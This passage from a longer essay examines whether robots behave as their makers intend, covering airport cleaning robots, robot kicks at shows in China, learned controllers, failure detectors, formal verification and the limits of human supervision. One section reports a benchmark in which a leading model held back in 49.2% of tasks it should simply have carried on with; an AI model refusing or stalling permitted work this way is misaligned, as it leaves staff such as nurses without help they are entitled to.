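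Hand-written controllers face changed conditions too, and the way people use a building can change within minutes even when its walls and floor stay the same. *Walking with Robots* (Brown, Pelikan and Broth, 2026) describes a hip-high cleaning robot that was sweeping in front of a closed gate at a large European airport, where it caused no trouble. Then a plane arrived and the gate opened. The robot drove into the gate area, got stuck behind a luggage trolley and stood in the way of people leaving the plane until the cleaning supervisor drove it out by hand.

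### Cleaning robots at an airport

Brown and colleagues worked with the airport's cleaning staff to record six hours of video. They followed two robots, the hip-high Ecobot 40 and a chest-high Nilfisk Liberty SC60, through three public areas during normal working hours. Two researchers walked along with handheld cameras, and for one session they mounted a third camera on the larger robot. From the footage they picked forty episodes that had gone wrong, gone especially smoothly, or seemed unusual or typical. They transcribed 22 shorter clips movement by movement.

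The robots mostly avoided collisions, but the way they did so caused problems. In one clip, a couple and a mother with her child are crossing a hall when a robot stops in their path. Had it kept going, it would probably have been out of the way before they arrived. Everyone halts for a few seconds, and the pedestrians can't tell whether the robot is letting them pass or is stuck. They start to walk around it, one group on each side. The robot then sets off again into the path of the mother and child, and she has to pull the child along almost at a run to get past.

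Pedestrians avoid this sort of muddle by continuously adjusting to each other. When a woman steps to the left, the man coming toward her can see that he should keep to his own side. Research on robot navigation reviewed by Brown and colleagues has found that robots can freeze in a crowd when they can't predict a path that keeps them far enough from everyone. A robot that treats people as obstacles, stops when they are close and restarts when there is room would behave much as this one did when it moved into the space cleared by the pedestrians' detour.

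Three people were queuing at a café when a robot headed for the gap between the first and the second. They moved apart to let it through. It stopped and wiggled from side to side, so the second person widened the gap. The robot stayed where it was while its steering wheel spun all the way to one side and then the other. Finally, it turned and went around the queue, where the third person had to move out of its way. The gap led only to the café counter. A person would have seen that the three were waiting for service and that it made no sense to walk between them, but the robot treated the gap as open floor.

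The longest disruption took place outside a toilet. Eight people were waiting, going in or coming out, some with luggage at their feet. The robot went back and forth about a metre from the doors. It drove toward the space between a couple and their bags, and they had to grab the bags and step back. Eventually it stopped in front of the toilet door. Brown and colleagues remark that simple navigation patterns can lead to this when a robot cleans along the edge of a space. Here, that edge included a doorway people were using.

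No learned controller had to misbehave for this to happen. The robots appear to have done roughly what their makers specified, which was to cover the floor without hitting anyone. Brown and colleagues say it would be unfair to grade them on social skills they were not designed to have. But it is hard to believe that anyone at the airport or the manufacturers wanted a robot to park in front of a toilet. They wanted clean floors in an airport that still worked for its passengers. The specification included coverage and contact, which are easy for a machine to measure, but left out the rest of what they wanted.

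The cleaners compensated for the robots' limitations. They took over when a robot came too close to people, and they preferred to send the robots out at night, when the gates were quieter. They also swept under the benches, where the robots couldn't reach, and sometimes cleaned again where a robot had already been. Even so, the staff regarded the robots as a success because they saved time and made the airport look modern. Whether the robots did what was intended depends on the aim, because they saved some labour but could not clean among passengers without a minder.

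The study can't show how common such problems are. Brown and colleagues say they chose the clips because they were revealing. They filmed two models at one airport, and their cameras may have drawn extra attention to the robots. Six hours is also a short time for judging safety, since even six hours without a hazardous event would rule out only rates above one every two hours. Some of the footage also shows staff driving the robots manually. The clips do show that a robot can obey its collision rule and still do things that nobody wanted. Most of the harm was a few seconds' delay, though a robot that stops in front of an exit could do worse in an emergency.

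### A kick in Xinjiang

On 1 June 2026, a humanoid robot giving a martial-arts show at an amusement park in Urumqi, China, hit a boy in the audience in the stomach with a roundhouse kick. He doubled over in pain, but his mother later said he was not seriously hurt. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536* lists the robot as probably a Unitree G1. This model weighs roughly 70 pounds, and its joints can produce over 100 newton metres of torque, according to the technology news site Futurism.

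There is little evidence that the robot was working "as intended" when it kicked the boy. The phrase comes from the subheading of Prada's Vice article, *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (2026), which attributes it to unnamed engineers. The article's text does not explain it. The AI Incident Database lists the exact cause as not established. The boy's parents said that staff were operating the robot and that it was not autonomous, according to *Robot humanoide golpea a un niño con una brutal patada voladora* (2026), a report by Russia's state broadcaster, RT en Español. Futurism also implies that someone was controlling the robot remotely.

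If the robot did work as intended, someone meant it to kick but did not mean the kick to hit the boy. The machine would be at fault if it had lost its balance, wandered off its mark or kicked without a command, but no published evidence shows that it did. It is plausible that the fault lay in the specification, which may have allowed a full-force kick without any check for people within reach. *机器人表演伤人，谁该为安全兜底？* (胡, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, quotes the engineer Zhou Di as saying that many shows do not reduce the robots' force or range of movement because the organisers want an impressive performance.

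The case against the staging is the clearest. There was no hard barrier and many children were watching from close up, according to 中国新闻周刊's *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (2026), a report by the magazine China Newsweek. A fence at the right distance would have protected the boy whether the cause was a bad command, a bad routine or a loss of balance. TVB News' *China robot attack on a boy mid-show* (2026) reports that commentators asked for buffer zones at robot shows after the incident. The specification also depends on the staging, because a routine that doesn't check for people is acceptable only if something else keeps them away.

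Other shows in China went wrong in different ways. The table draws on the accounts of 中国新闻周刊 and 胡.

| Place and date | Reported event | Barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Science museum, Xiangyang, November 2025 | An operator misjudged the distance and a kick hit a girl in the face | None |
| Shopping centre, Chengdu, February 2026 | A robot left its preset path, moved toward the crowd and knocked over an elderly spectator | None |
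| Shopping centre, Linyi, March 2026 | A boy crossed the cordon and a robot's leg hit him during a martial-arts routine | A cordon |
| Amusement park, Urumqi, June 2026 | A kick hit a boy in the stomach; cause not established | None |

Only the Chengdu robot reportedly departed from its programmed path, so it is the most likely case of machine failure. In Linyi, the organisers had put up a cordon and staff had repeatedly told people to keep back, but children climbed over it to touch the robots. The rental company said that the robot could not stop its routine in time. A robot that finishes its routine regardless of who is nearby is safe only if spectators stay behind the cordon.

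Unlike the Urumqi incident, the one at Xiangyang's science museum happened in a public institution. A robot kicked a five-year-old girl who had come with her kindergarten, and she lost four teeth and needed three stitches. According to *宇树机器人踢掉女孩牙齿，涉事方回应* (2026), a report in the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报, staff were rehearsing a show that had not yet opened to the public. Here too the accounts point to a person's misjudgement rather than to odd behaviour the controller had learned.

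These kicks are therefore weaker evidence for the premise than they appear in the videos. If an operator ordered the kick in Urumqi, the robot was following a command when it kicked the boy. The airport robots are better evidence because they were driving themselves when they got in people's way, although they hurt nobody in the published clips.

### Whether better specification would remove these faults

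An engineer could reply that all of these are ordinary faults. The simulated hand stopped its trick once the evaluators could judge depth. Hiding the car's past motion removed the shortcut in *ChauffeurNet*. An airport could use its timetable to keep cleaning robots away from a gate whenever a plane is due. On this view, robots are at a stage that lifts and cars once went through, and engineers will update the specification after each accident until few accidents remain.

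For the shows in China, this objection is largely right. Zhou Di's remedies include hard barriers around robots that kick or swing their arms, limits on force and range of movement, an emergency stop within easy reach and trained operators. These are old ideas that do not require understanding the controller. One amusement park manager told 中国新闻周刊 that his park already bans large, fast movements while robots interact with children and clears the crowd before robots perform big movements. But a former robot renter told 胡 that a quick learner can pick up the controls in an hour or two and needs no licence. Beijing is testing a stricter system for commercial shows, with a safety officer on site and an electronic fence that keeps the robot inside the performance area.

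A stage is easy to specify, however, because nobody except the robot needs to be on it. An airport cannot fence off its passengers, and a hospital robot that never came near patients would be of little use on a ward. In such places, better specification means writing down what people take for granted. Brown and colleagues list three things a robot should take into account when it moves: how people respond to each other's movements from moment to moment, which people belong together, and what a place is for. For example, a robot waiting for a lift should stand where people can see that it is waiting. Brown and colleagues do not settle how engineers should turn these ideas into software.

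They also insist that the troubles they filmed are "not minor technical glitches but fundamental breakdowns". Their evidence supports a narrower claim, that two cleaning robots did not understand queues and doorways. By the researchers' own account, these robots may not have been particularly advanced. Vision-language models can recognise a queue in a photograph, so a newer robot need not have the same problem. It would still have to act on what it recognised, in time and in a way that people could understand, though there is no reason to think that this is impossible.

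Added rules can also conflict with each other and with the robot's job. Suppose a hospital requires its delivery robot to stay at least one metre from everyone. A visitor who takes up half a metre is standing in the middle of a corridor 2.5 metres wide, which leaves one metre on either side of her. The robot is 0.8 metres wide, so it needs 1.8 metres to pass, and it stops until she moves. If the hospital cuts the required distance to 20 centimetres, the robot can just squeeze past along the wall, closer than many patients would like. Neither setting is a mistake, but the hospital wants the robot both to keep its distance and to get its deliveries done, and in this corridor it can't fully do both. A learned controller has to make the same trade-off, but nobody can look up the distance it uses.

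The trade-off also depends on whom the designers ask. A cleaning manager may want the whole floor mopped by noon, while passengers want to get to the toilet. Both wishes are reasonable, and someone has to choose between them to write a more detailed specification. This is better than leaving the choice to whichever engineer sets the default, but the robot still will not do what everybody intended.

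Adding a line to the specification is also harder with a learned controller. An engineer can change a faulty hand-written rule directly and examine what depends on it. If a controller has learned to ignore stop signs, the engineer instead changes the examples or the way the training program uses them, and the training then adjusts the numbers that govern everything else the robot does. Tools like Agia's may shorten the search for the examples responsible, but they start from behaviour that somebody has already observed, so they help most after a failure has shown up in testing or in use.

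It is fair to call these faults ordinary, which means robots do not go wrong because they have acquired a will of their own. The premise still holds, because even a much better specification would leave some behavior that designers did not intend. Better specification would defeat the larger argument if the remaining unintended behavior were rare and harmless, or if makers knew in advance where it would occur. A robot behind a fence on a stage can come close to that standard. The cleaning robots at the airport did not, and passengers waiting outside the toilet discovered the problem.

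## Whether makers can predict how a learned controller will behave

The makers of the airport's cleaning robots could have worked out from the robots' rules what a machine that sweeps along edges would do at a toilet door. A learned controller has no such rules for its makers to read, only trained numbers called parameters. GR00T, Nvidia's vision-language-action model for robots, has about three billion of them.

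An engineer can look up any of these parameters, but no single one sets how far the robot stays from people or whether it slows down near crutches. The controller uses each one to calculate nearly every movement, and each one's effect depends on the others and on the camera image. If she doubled one, she would have to run the controller to find out what had changed.

Some controllers also involve chance. π0 ("pi-zero"), a vision-language-action model from the company Physical Intelligence, starts each plan from random noise and refines it into a movement, so the same image and instruction can lead to different movements. In *SentryVLA*, Lyu, Chen and Beksi (2026) ran the model 30 times on each of ten simulated tasks, each with a different grocery item. It succeeded in 90% of attempts with the ketchup but only 3% with the orange juice, although a person who can pick up one can pick up the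 other.

Once Lyu and colleagues had run the test, however, anyone could predict that π0 would do better with the ketchup. A maker can estimate how often its controller will fail without knowing when, much as an insurer can estimate how many houses will burn down without knowing which ones. A hospital could accept that uncertainty if the failures were rare and mild enough. But the estimates hold only for conditions like those in the tests, so the premise depends on how well makers can predict what happens when conditions change.

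### What testing leaves out

Suppose that ten features of a hospital corridor might affect a robot's behavior, such as the lighting, the floor and what people are wearing, and that each has five settings. That makes about 9.8 million combinations. Testing each combination 30 times, for one minute each time, would take a single robot 557 years. Simulators are faster, but makers still test only some combinations and assume that the controller will behave much the same in similar conditions.

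Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies*, tested how far that assumption holds for camera positions. They trained controllers in simulation on part of the range of positions and tested them on the rest. Their training method penalises a controller for planning different movements when two cameras show the same scene. It improved results over ordinary training on the same images when they moved the camera around the table, changed its distance or rotated it beyond anything in the training images.

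The new method did worse than ordinary training in both tests with the camera raised by 15 degrees, even though the training images included cameras raised by 8 degrees. Someone who had seen only the other three results would have expected another improvement.

### Real robots in changed conditions

Lyu and colleagues also trained π0 further on 100 recordings of six tabletop tasks and ran it on a real robot arm. They measured its performance on two of the tasks in normal conditions and after three mild changes, with 30 trials for each combination of task and condition. One task was to move a bottle of wipes near a red cup, and the other was to put a grey cube on a white plate. The table gives the share of trials that succeeded.

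| Condition | Bottle near cup | Cube onto plate |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Changed lighting | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Camera moved | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Cluttered table | 0.43 | 0.40 |

Under changed lighting, the controller's success rates were 0.47 and 0.43, which is only one fewer success in thirty on each task than in normal conditions. Thirty trials are too few to distinguish so small a difference from luck, since 15 successes in 30 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 33% to 67%. The bigger problem is that the controller failed about half the time in normal conditions.

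GR00T failed more often in a larger test. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, trained it further on 510 demonstrations of eight tabletop tasks, such as closing a drawer or putting a mushroom on a plate. It then failed in 254 of 399 runs on a real arm (64%). In 57% of those failures, the gripper never got a secure hold on the object. In 9%, the arm dropped something, knocked it over or pushed it away, which could hurt someone if the object were a cup of hot coffee. The count covers all failures to do the task and does not show how many were hazardous.

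The kind of failure also varied with the setting. In 2,180 simulated runs of GR00T, the most common failure was going for the wrong object, at 37% of the total. On the real arm, it made up about 1%. The tasks were different, so this is not a fair test of the simulator, but a maker who had seen only the simulated runs would have prepared for a failure that was rare on the real arm.

Moving the camera hurt a real robot arm's performance much more on one task than on another. Huang and colleagues trained π0.5, a successor to π0, on three tasks filmed by three cameras, then tested it with the camera in three new places. With ordinary training, the arm's successes at taking headphones off a stand fell from 25 in 30 attempts to 5, while its successes at closing a laptop lid fell only from 30 to 26. The researchers note that the new views partly hid the headphones' thin band just as the gripper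 closed in, whereas a laptop lid is large and its hinge limits how it can move. An experienced engineer might have guessed which task would suffer more, but probably not by how much.

These are research set-ups, not products in service, and the researchers often chose conditions that would provoke failure. Huang and colleagues blanked out the camera on the arm's wrist because it would have given the controller an unchanging view. Podolinsky and colleagues added simulated scenes in which something blocked the camera, because the controllers otherwise failed too rarely to study. A few hundred demonstrations is also not much training. The humanoid in the Mercedes-Benz trial, which used a newer model, succeeded 96% of the time. The failure rates above are therefore a poor guide to how often a hospital robot would fail, but they show how hard it is to carry a result over from one task or setting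 to the next.

Makers can train for changes they expect. In Huang and colleagues' simulation, a controller trained with one fixed camera succeeded in 91% of runs when the camera stayed in place and 17% after it moved. Training on images from many camera positions raised the success rate with a moved camera to 80%, and the new method raised it to 87%. On the real arm, the method raised successes in the headphone task with a moved camera from 5 to 14 in 30. A maker that expects cleaners to knock the camera can prevent much of the trouble this way. But the maker has to think of the change first, and at the airport that would have meant anticipating a queue outside a toilet.

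### Recognising danger in words and in pictures

When a reasoning model directs the robot, its maker also has to predict the model's judgement. ASIMOV-2.0, a set of tests that Google DeepMind's robotics team published in September 2025, gives a baseline for that judgement. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) bases the text questions on injury reports from American hospitals. In one question, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth, and the model has to pick the most likely injury from four options. On questions like this, the best models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic averaged 92.3%.

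The models did much worse with pictures. In this part of the test, a model receives a physical limit of the robot, such as a maximum load of 20 kilograms, and an image of several objects, and must point to the ones the robot may lift. Pointing at a forbidden object counts as a violation, and the models' violation rates ranged from 38.6% to 75%. Some models also struggled with video, and GPT-5 was far less accurate at recognising risks in video than in text. A maker who had tested these models only with text would have badly overestimated how safely they could direct a robot that relies on cameras.

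Newer models do better, though published details are sparse. Hansen and Xu report that Gemini Robotics ER 2, a reasoning model from July 2026, beat its predecessor and other leading models at respecting physical limits and detecting people nearby. When directing a humanoid, the model stopped the robot if a person came close and restarted it only when the area was clear. Google DeepMind's model card describes the gains as significant but gives no figures.

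Google DeepMind (2026) announced Gemini Robotics 2 together with ASIMOV-Agentic, a benchmark for models that send commands to other software. According to The Robot Report, it measures whether the reasoning model refuses unsafe tool calls and whether it asks a person to clarify an instruction. These decisions are closer to what a robot's reasoning model does at work than picking an injury from a list.

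The model card also prohibits customers from using the company's robotics models for safety-critical work, such as healthcare and transportation. A hospital that let the model direct a robot around patients therefore could not cite the maker's assurance. The ban does not prove that the model is dangerous, because companies write such terms partly to limit their liability.

*EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, November 2026) gave sixteen models a harder test of 1,632 tasks, some with a single image and some with a sequence. The model must decide whether the robot should carry on, take precautions, ask a question or refuse. In a sequence, it can also have the robot recover from a mistake or hand over to a person. It must also name the risk and propose a workable next step, and an answer counts only if every part is right. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, with 56.1% on single images and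 61.5% on sequences. GPT-6 Astra scored 55.8% and 57.2%.

Most of the errors were overcautious. On single images, Claude Opus 5.5 never accepted a harmful request. It held back in 49.2% of cases where it should simply have carried on, and it carried on without a safeguard in 4.6% of cases that needed one. A robot with this judgement would hold up nurses far more often than it endangered patients, but it would still omit a needed safeguard in about one hazardous task in 22.

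In sequences that called for precautions, even when GPT-6 Astra chose the right type of response and named the right risk, it proposed inadequate handling in 27.1% of cases. After Cui and colleagues trained two small models on 40,000 extra examples, the models' overall scores rose, but they more often handed over to a person when the robot could have recovered by itself. All the images came from an AI video generator and the models answered in text, so these results cover the models' judgement but not how well a robot would carry out their answers.

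### Alarms for a controller that is about to fail

Even when makers cannot predict a failure months in advance, software may be able to detect it a second or two before it happens. This software, called a failure detector, runs alongside the controller. At every step, it calculates a score that should rise as failure becomes more likely. When the score crosses a threshold, the detector raises an alarm, and the robot can stop, try again or call for help.

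Researchers calculate the score in several ways. Podolinsky and colleagues trained a small network to recognise patterns that appear just before a failure in GR00T's internal values, the intermediate results of its calculations. Lyu and colleagues measure how far a controller's internal values are from those in successful runs. Agia checks whether the controller behaves inconsistently by repeatedly replacing its plans with very different ones. The last two methods calculate the score without recordings of failures.

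One common way to calibrate the threshold is to collect successful runs, in which any alarm would be false, and note the highest score in each. Suppose engineers have 19 such runs and will accept false alarms in 10% of successful runs. They set the threshold at the 18th-lowest score. The highest score from a new successful run is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 2-in-20 chance of exceeding the threshold. In general, for n runs and an accepted false-alarm rate α, the threshold is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

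Nobody needs to understand the controller to do this calculation, but it does not limit how many failures are missed, and it works only if the new run happens under the same conditions as the old ones. When Podolinsky and colleagues applied the method to unfamiliar tasks in simulation, it met its false-alarm target in at most 21% of 14 experiments. They therefore developed a calibration that limits both false alarms and missed or late warnings, and returns no threshold if the data cannot support both limits. On unfamiliar tasks, its false-alarm limit held in 40% to 86% of the experiments where it returned a threshold.

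They also tested their detector on the real arm, averaging its results over false-alarm rates of up to 40%. It gave timely warning of about 48% of failures on familiar tasks and 26% on unfamiliar ones, where a maker would need it most. Random alarms would have caught roughly 20%. The samples were small.

Lyu and colleagues had more success with a single, well-defined danger. They placed an object beyond the arm's reach, so the arm stretched until its built-in safety system stopped it. The safety system stopped the arm in all 20 trials without their detector and in 4 of 20 with it, because the detector paused the arm earlier in the other 16. In 600 simulated runs, the detector flagged all 65 cases that reached an unsafe state but missed 103 of the 259 failures. This is encouraging if dangerous failures usually look strange.

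The same detector was much weaker on some tasks. It scored a failed run higher than a successful one about 98% of the time on one set of familiar simulated tasks, but only 56% of the time on another, where chance would give 50%. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that the detector can miss failures that resemble normal operation. When a robot turns a corner too close to a man on crutches, its controller's internal values may be much like those during harmless turns.

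Engineers can make a failure detector more robust by calibrating it on more varied runs. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) added runs with clutter, unfamiliar objects and reworded instructions, which improved detection on a real robot arm with both controllers they tried. With one controller, π0, the detector's score on a measure that balances missed failures against false alarms rose from 0.41 to 0.54, where 1 is perfect. But predicting failure every time would have scored 0.73, because more than half the runs failed. Rajaprakash and colleagues also warn that the detector may still do badly under changes they did not include in calibration.

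Failures should be much rarer in a hospital than in these laboratories, which makes each alarm less informative. Podolinsky and colleagues give the formula for the share of alarms that are real:

share of real alarms = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

If a detector catches half of all failures and raises a false alarm on a fifth of successful runs, about four in five of its alarms would be real in a laboratory where 64% of runs fail. On the two hospital robots in Texas, which make 26,000 trips a year, the same detector would raise 13 real alarms and about 5,200 false ones a year at the hypothetical failure rate of one in a thousand. A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more of the failures.

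### The argument from undecidability

A more ambitious argument is that predicting an AI system's behaviour is mathematically impossible. It rests on Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Rice proved that if some programs have a certain property in what they do and others lack it, no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether it has that property.

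No checker can tell, for every program, whether it would ever order a robot to move faster than one metre per second. Suppose one could. Take any program, P, and write a robot program that first runs P while keeping the robot still and then, if P finishes, orders two metres per second. The robot program breaks the speed limit exactly when P finishes, so the checker could be used to find out whether any given program will finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program, so the checker cannot exist.

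The theorem is correct, but it rules out only a single procedure that works for all programs. Engineers need an answer only for the program they are working on, and they can choose to write one that is easy to check. For example, if the last step before the motors replaces any order above one metre per second with exactly one metre per second, the motors clearly never receive a higher order, whatever the learned controller puts out. The theorem also applies to hand-written software, so it does not explain why learned controllers are harder to predict.

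A learned controller is an easier case in one respect, because a network of fixed size does a fixed number of calculations for each pass and then stops. The number of possible camera images is also finite, so a computer could in principle try them all, but in practice there are far too many. Huang and colleagues' controllers take images of 224 by 224 pixels. With three colour values per pixel and 256 levels for each, the number of possible images has more than 362,000 digits. Mathematical methods can sometimes avoid having to try each image separately by dealing with many at once.

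### What formal verification covers

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a specification for every input in a defined set. The first difficulty is writing the specification. *Making Embodied AI Reliable* (Zheng, Weerakoon and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda from a meeting on testing and verification, notes that a goal such as "do not harm humans" is too ambiguous to formalise. Individual pixels are precise enough to use in a specification, but they have no useful meaning by themselves. To prove that a robot always slows down for someone on crutches, an engineer would need a formula that identifies every image containing crutches, and nobody knows how to write one.

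Zheng and colleagues say that verifying the whole system end to end is computationally intractable. They recommend proving claims about its parts, in the form "if this part receives correct information, it will do that". Suppose a robot travels at one metre per second, takes 0.2 seconds to react and brakes at one metre per second squared. It covers 0.2 metres before braking and 0.5 metres while braking. An engineer can therefore prove that it will stop before reaching a person standing still if the sensors correctly measure her distance as at least a metre and the brakes work. The proof holds for any corridor and any learned controller, as long as the controller cannot override the brakes.

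If the sensors miss a man in a dark coat, the robot hits him even though the proof is valid. The uncertainty has moved from the controller to the sensors, which is progress because detecting whether something is within a metre is much easier than predicting what a controller with three billion parameters will do next. A laser scanner can often detect this without any learned software.

Assumptions like these can fail in use, so Zheng and colleagues also want software that monitors them while the robot works. If one fails, the robot could keep to a smaller area, ask a person for help or switch to a simpler controller. This protects people only if the monitor detects the failure, and monitors that depend on learned patterns have the same weaknesses as failure detectors.

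Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares such layers of protection to slices of Swiss cheese, in which "no single slice is a perfect barrier". The layers help most when they fail under different conditions. A change of light that causes errors in a controller may also cause errors in a detector that reads the controller's internal values, but a contact bumper would still work because it doesn't depend on light.

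Makers cannot list in advance every situation in which a learned controller will fail, and their estimates of how often it will fail become unreliable when conditions change. But they do not always need to predict failures, because they can limit what the robot can do. A delivery robot can do its job at walking pace, so a fixed speed limit makes many of its unpredicted movements fairly harmless. A robot that lifts patients out of bed needs enough force to injure them, so its maker has to predict much more of what it will do.

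## Whether human supervisors catch a robot's mistakes in time

A hospital that cannot know when its robot will go wrong can still assign someone to watch it. Psychologists doubted this arrangement long before learned controllers existed. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automating an industrial plant can make the operator's job harder instead of removing it.

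Designers automate a job because they think people do it badly, but they leave people the tasks that nobody could work out how to automate. Usually the operator must watch the machine and take over when it fails. Taking over demands more skill than normal running, because something has already gone wrong, yet an operator who only watches gets no practice. An operator who has to act at once also has no time to get a feel for what the process is doing, while those who run a plant by hand may come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to do so.

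Checking a computer's decisions is even harder if the plant installed the computer because it decides faster than people and weighs more factors. The operator can't follow each decision and can only judge whether the results look acceptable, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task".

That last point applies less to a robot in a corridor. The operator of a chemical plant has to infer what is happening from instruments, but anyone can see a 300-pound machine heading for a patient. A supervisor doesn't need to understand the controller's calculations to know that she should stop the robot. Lack of practice is still a problem. A supervisor who has not steered the robot by hand for six months may be slow to back it out of a doorway while an emergency team waits.

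### Attention during a long watch

During the Second World War, radar operators got worse at spotting targets the longer they kept watch. The psychologist Norman Mackworth reproduced the effect in the laboratory in the 1940s. *An investigation of cardiac vagal tone over time*, a study of heart activity and attention, reports that the decline in his two-hour task was most marked after 30 minutes. Later researchers found that the decline could begin within five minutes, depending on the task. Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person can keep their attention on a screen where very little happens for only about half an hour.

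Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, rank it among the most robust findings in cognitive psychology, but its cause is still in dispute. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, describe two explanations that researchers have tried to distinguish between since the 1960s. Observers may become less able to tell a target from everything else, or they may start to require more evidence before reporting one.

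Suppose a supervisor mentally gives every scene on her screen a danger score. Ordinary scenes average 0 and dangerous ones average 2, both with a standard deviation of 1, and she stops the robot when the score is above 1. She then catches 84% of the dangerous scenes and stops the robot needlessly in 16% of the ordinary ones. An hour later, she catches only 50% of the dangerous scenes. If she has become reluctant to press the button and now waits for a score above 2, her needless stops fall to about 2%. If instead dangerous scenes now look more ordinary to her and average 1, her needless stops stay at 16%.

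A hospital could therefore learn something about the cause by counting needless stops, and the best remedy may depend on the cause. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, a review, reports an argument that much of the decline comes from people requiring stronger evidence before they respond, not from weaker perception. If so, a hospital might recover part of the loss by promising supervisors that nobody will blame them for a needless stop. If perception is failing, shorter watches and regular breaks make more sense.

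Supervising a robot is duller when it rarely fails. If a robot has one hazardous event per 1,000 hours, a supervisor who watches it for 1,700 hours a year will see one or two a year. Bainbridge concluded that an automatic alarm has to do this kind of monitoring, which raises the question of who will notice when the alarm breaks. She added that making the operator write down readings doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

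Human supervision can fail even when the supervisor is on the spot. In March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, with a safety driver at the wheel, when it struck and killed a pedestrian. Investigators found that the driver had been watching a television show on her phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board also criticised Uber for doing too little to make sure she watched the road.

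### Deferring to the machine

A supervisor who is paying attention may still go along with a mistake because of automation bias, the tendency to accept an output mainly because a machine produced it. In a 2023 experiment, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience.

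That experiment and the Uber crash are both examples in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. The paper lists twelve flawed assumptions about oversight and illustrates each with a case.

| Flawed assumption | The EDPS's example |
|---|---|
| The system will only meet the conditions it was built for | A Tesla on Autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky in 2016 |
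| It will hand over to a person in unusual cases | A British symptom checker failed to detect heart attacks |
| Automation does not affect human judgement | Radiologists followed wrong AI suggestions |
| A decision is not automated if a person supervises it | Police in Durham, England, often followed a reoffending score |
| Supervisors have the authority to decide | An advisory group could not change England's 2020 exam-grading algorithm |
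| People and machines work better together | Boeing 737 MAX pilots struggled to override an automatic system |
| Supervisors have a workable way to override | Overworked advisers in Polish job centres had little guidance on overrides |
| Explanations improve oversight | Clinicians chose worse treatments when wrong advice came with a simple explanation |
| Oversight makes up for a system's flaws | Oncologists lacked the time and tools to challenge IBM Watson's advice |
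| Supervisors know what to do | Basque judges and police had too little training to interpret a violence-risk score |
| Supervisors are able to do it | The Uber safety driver was distracted |
| Supervisors want to reduce the risk | Australian officials under pressure for volume issued welfare debt notices without proper review |

The EDPS chose these cases because supervision failed in them, so they cannot show how often it works. Most concern paperwork or medical advice, where the reviewer usually had more than a few seconds to act. With a robot, automation bias may simply mean waiting. A supervisor who has seen the robot stop for people many times will expect it to stop again, and when she realises that it won't, it may be too late to intervene.

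### Following a faulty robot

Paul Robinette and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology ran the best-known experiment on excessive trust in robots. According to Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016), a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" led volunteers, most of them college students, to a conference room to fill in a survey. A hidden researcher was steering it. With some volunteers, it first went into the wrong room and circled twice. The team then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, the robot pointed them to an exit at the back of the building instead of the marked doorway they had come in through.

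All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, including the half who had just watched it perform badly. In variations with another 16 volunteers, some followed the robot even after an experimenter had told them it was broken. Volunteers questioned its directions only when it made obvious errors during the emergency itself, and even then some followed its directions toward a dark room blocked by furniture.

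These people were more like bystanders than supervisors. Nobody had asked them to check the robot or given them a stop button, and a stranger in a smoky building might reasonably assume that an emergency robot knows of a safer exit. They also knew they were in a study. The review *Conventions and research challenges in considering trust with socially assistive robots* cites an experiment in which participants followed a robot partly because they were enthusiastic about taking part in science.

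Tests without real smoke have given different results. *The Development of Overtrust* notes that people in the team's earlier virtual studies did not follow a robot that had performed badly. Alan Wagner, who worked on the 2016 experiment, later ran another virtual evacuation, in which a robot offered to lead each participant to an exit. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Wagner, 2021) reports that 75% followed the robot when it had made no mistakes. The share fell to 60% after a mistake, to 45% if a crowd was running the other way, and to below 12% with both. People evidently can take a robot's record into account, at least when they are safe at a computer.

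People find it harder to resist bad advice when they are uncertain. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook, Holman and colleagues showed 135 people rapid series of images marked as containing enemies or civilians, then asked them to recall how one image had been marked. A humanoid robot then gave an opinion that, unknown to the participants, was random. When it disagreed with them, they changed their answer 58.3% of the time. Their accuracy was 72.1% before they heard from the robot and 53.8% after it disagreed, not much better than guessing.

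The participants who changed their minds had been less sure to begin with. A supervisor who can plainly see a robot about to touch someone has little reason to doubt herself. A supervisor is more likely to defer to the robot if the video is too blurred to tell a person from a laundry trolley and the robot's display shows that the path is clear.

### What experience changes

Training might help. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) compared experienced supervisors with beginners. The 27 participants watched a simulated tracked robot explore four tunnels by itself. In each tunnel, the robot eventually got stuck or took a poor route. Participants could step in once per tunnel by marking a point for the robot to drive to. The researchers then ran the simulation forward to see how much more of the tunnel the robot covered.

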